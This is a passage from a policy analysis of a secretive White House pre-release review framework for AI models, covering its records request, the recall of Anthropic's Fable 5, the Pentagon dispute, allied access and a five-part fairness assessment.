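The framework exempts open-weight models from review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the administration wanted to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race to China. The exemption is reasonable while open-weight models are well behind the frontier, and it spares smaller developers a review. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if these models caught up, they would be the ones for which review before release mattered most.

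Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and bears the date 31 July.
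- Another record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited when asked for the framework's legal basis.
- The other 28, from 25 June to 17 September, are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and relied partly on an exemption for classified information. Yet in August an official had suggested that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters that the government did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Either the government classified the framework later, or the official spoke imprecisely.

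The index confirms that there was a partner list, which the government said it derived from confidential customer lists. A company that was not already buying from a leading AI developer may therefore have had little chance of joining. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration.

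The administration also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause cut off one of the public's few official sources of information about dangerous models.

### Security or favouritism

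There is a serious case for what officials did. Agencies need many months to write an ordinary federal rule, but a jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon. Officials cannot explain exactly how a jailbreak works without teaching it to others. If a benchmark were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA can detect. An adversary could use even a list of partners to find organisations from which to steal access to the strongest hacking tools.

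Some critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, writes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But these arguments support keeping the evidence, the benchmark and the names secret much more than they support hiding the procedure. The government could say who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to apply without revealing any test questions.

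Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new ones. That is a good objection to recalling a model for any jailbreak, but it does not settle whether this jailbreak was dangerous.

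Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues, as Ball did in June, that the government had in practice created a licensing system, and objects that no law authorised it. Conner writes that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps did. The government set the standard, chose who got early access and approved the public release. Companies could legally refuse to take part, but they had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6 just two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

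OpenAI's public statements suggest that it would not have chosen the delay. But the timing does not prove that the company gave in to a threat, since it may have shared the government's concerns. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

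Conner's greater fear is favouritism. He imagines a president giving his own party's national committee, but not the other party's, early access before an election, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's when the president's family has invested in that rival. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but nobody outside the government and the companies could easily find out if it did.

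### The Pentagon as a customer

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the government, as a customer, over which of them decides how the government may use Claude. During months of negotiations with the Defense Department, Anthropic insisted that the military must not use Claude for surveillance inside the United States or to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, according to Law Commentary's *Anthropic Sues Trump Administration Over Pentagon Blacklisting of Its AI Technology*.

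In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which blocks Pentagon suppliers from using Claude. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety (OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, 2026). A second case, which it filed in an appeals court in Washington, concerned the law on supply-chain risks in government purchasing. Dozens of researchers from its competitors OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. They told the court that existing AI systems could not safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

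The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments and the laws of war should determine what soldiers may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic can reply that a company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks the product cannot safely serve. The two positions are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and OpenAI did sign a contract to provide AI on classified systems. But the designation went beyond a change of supplier by pressuring other companies to stop using Claude.

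The administration was still fighting in federal court in August to keep the designation, according to the Center for American Progress. The dispute also makes the June order harder to judge. Without knowing the reasons for the order, outsiders cannot tell whether officials saw a real danger in Fable 5 or whether the dispute made them quicker to act against Anthropic than against another company.

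### Allies without access

The June order made no exception for America's allies. As worded, it barred even the British officials whose institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) criticised it for cutting off a researcher in London and a whole company in Berlin at once, as if they were as dangerous as users in China or Iran.

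Christakis, a professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, was less alarmed, writing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be disproportionate, but that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The order also cut off Americans, which supports that reading. But this may not reassure a European hospital or bank, which would lose the service even if the order wasn't aimed at Europe.

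Allied governments were more guarded in public. In August, Axios reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). They may have preferred to negotiate in private with a government whose approval they might need. In October, Conner still considered it unknown whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

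### Judging the episode

The American system did badly on all five tests, although not equally badly.

| Test | What the government did | What would have met the test |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Classified the benchmark and withheld the framework | Publish the procedure and the criteria for partners, but keep the benchmark secret |
| Stated reasons | Cited national security, with no details in the letter | Give the developer written reasons, and the public a summary |
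| Equal treatment | Restricted two rivals by different means, and showed the framework only to invited companies | Apply the same tests, notice and rules to every comparable model |
| Time limit | Limited its own early access to 30 days, but set no limit on the partner stage | Make every restriction lapse on a fixed date unless officials renew it with reasons |
| Review by a court | Disclaimed enforceable rights, and often used requests instead of orders | Hold a prompt hearing before a judge who can see classified evidence |

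The government's failure to publish a standard is the hardest to excuse. It has not told companies how to become a trusted partner, so they cannot tell whether officials have applied the criteria fairly. Anthropic, by contrast, tells applicants to its cybersecurity programme how old their business registration must be.

The evidence on equal treatment is more mixed. The government delayed OpenAI's model two weeks later, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply wanted to punish Anthropic. But OpenAI could discuss its plans with officials before the launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using. There may have been a good reason for the difference, such as a danger that officials discovered only after Fable 5 was on sale. Stan (2026) also points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had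 seen the framework's rules, while most open-source developers had not. Open-weight models are exempt, but a start-up planning a closed model would have to guess what the government might ask of it.

Courts can review a written order much more easily than a request. Before the letter to Anthropic, an article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. The government avoided that problem with Anthropic by relying on an existing export law. It asked OpenAI to cooperate, so there was no order for a judge to cancel. A company may also decide not to sue because it needs the government's goodwill for future releases.

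The government could have met the tests without much delay. Officials could have sent the same letter at the same hour on 12 June, with a page of reasons and an expiry date 14 days later. A judge could have examined the classified evidence in private during those two weeks and extended the order if the danger was real. Without an extension, the restrictions would have ended on 26 June, four days earlier than they did.

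Rasser argues that the government also needs remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. For instance, it could have told Anthropic to block the particular technique or to let only verified users use Fable 5 to work on software flaws. Either remedy would have required officials who understood the model well enough to say what was wrong with it. The bills before Congress would give the government clearer powers to stop a model but would not by themselves provide those officials.
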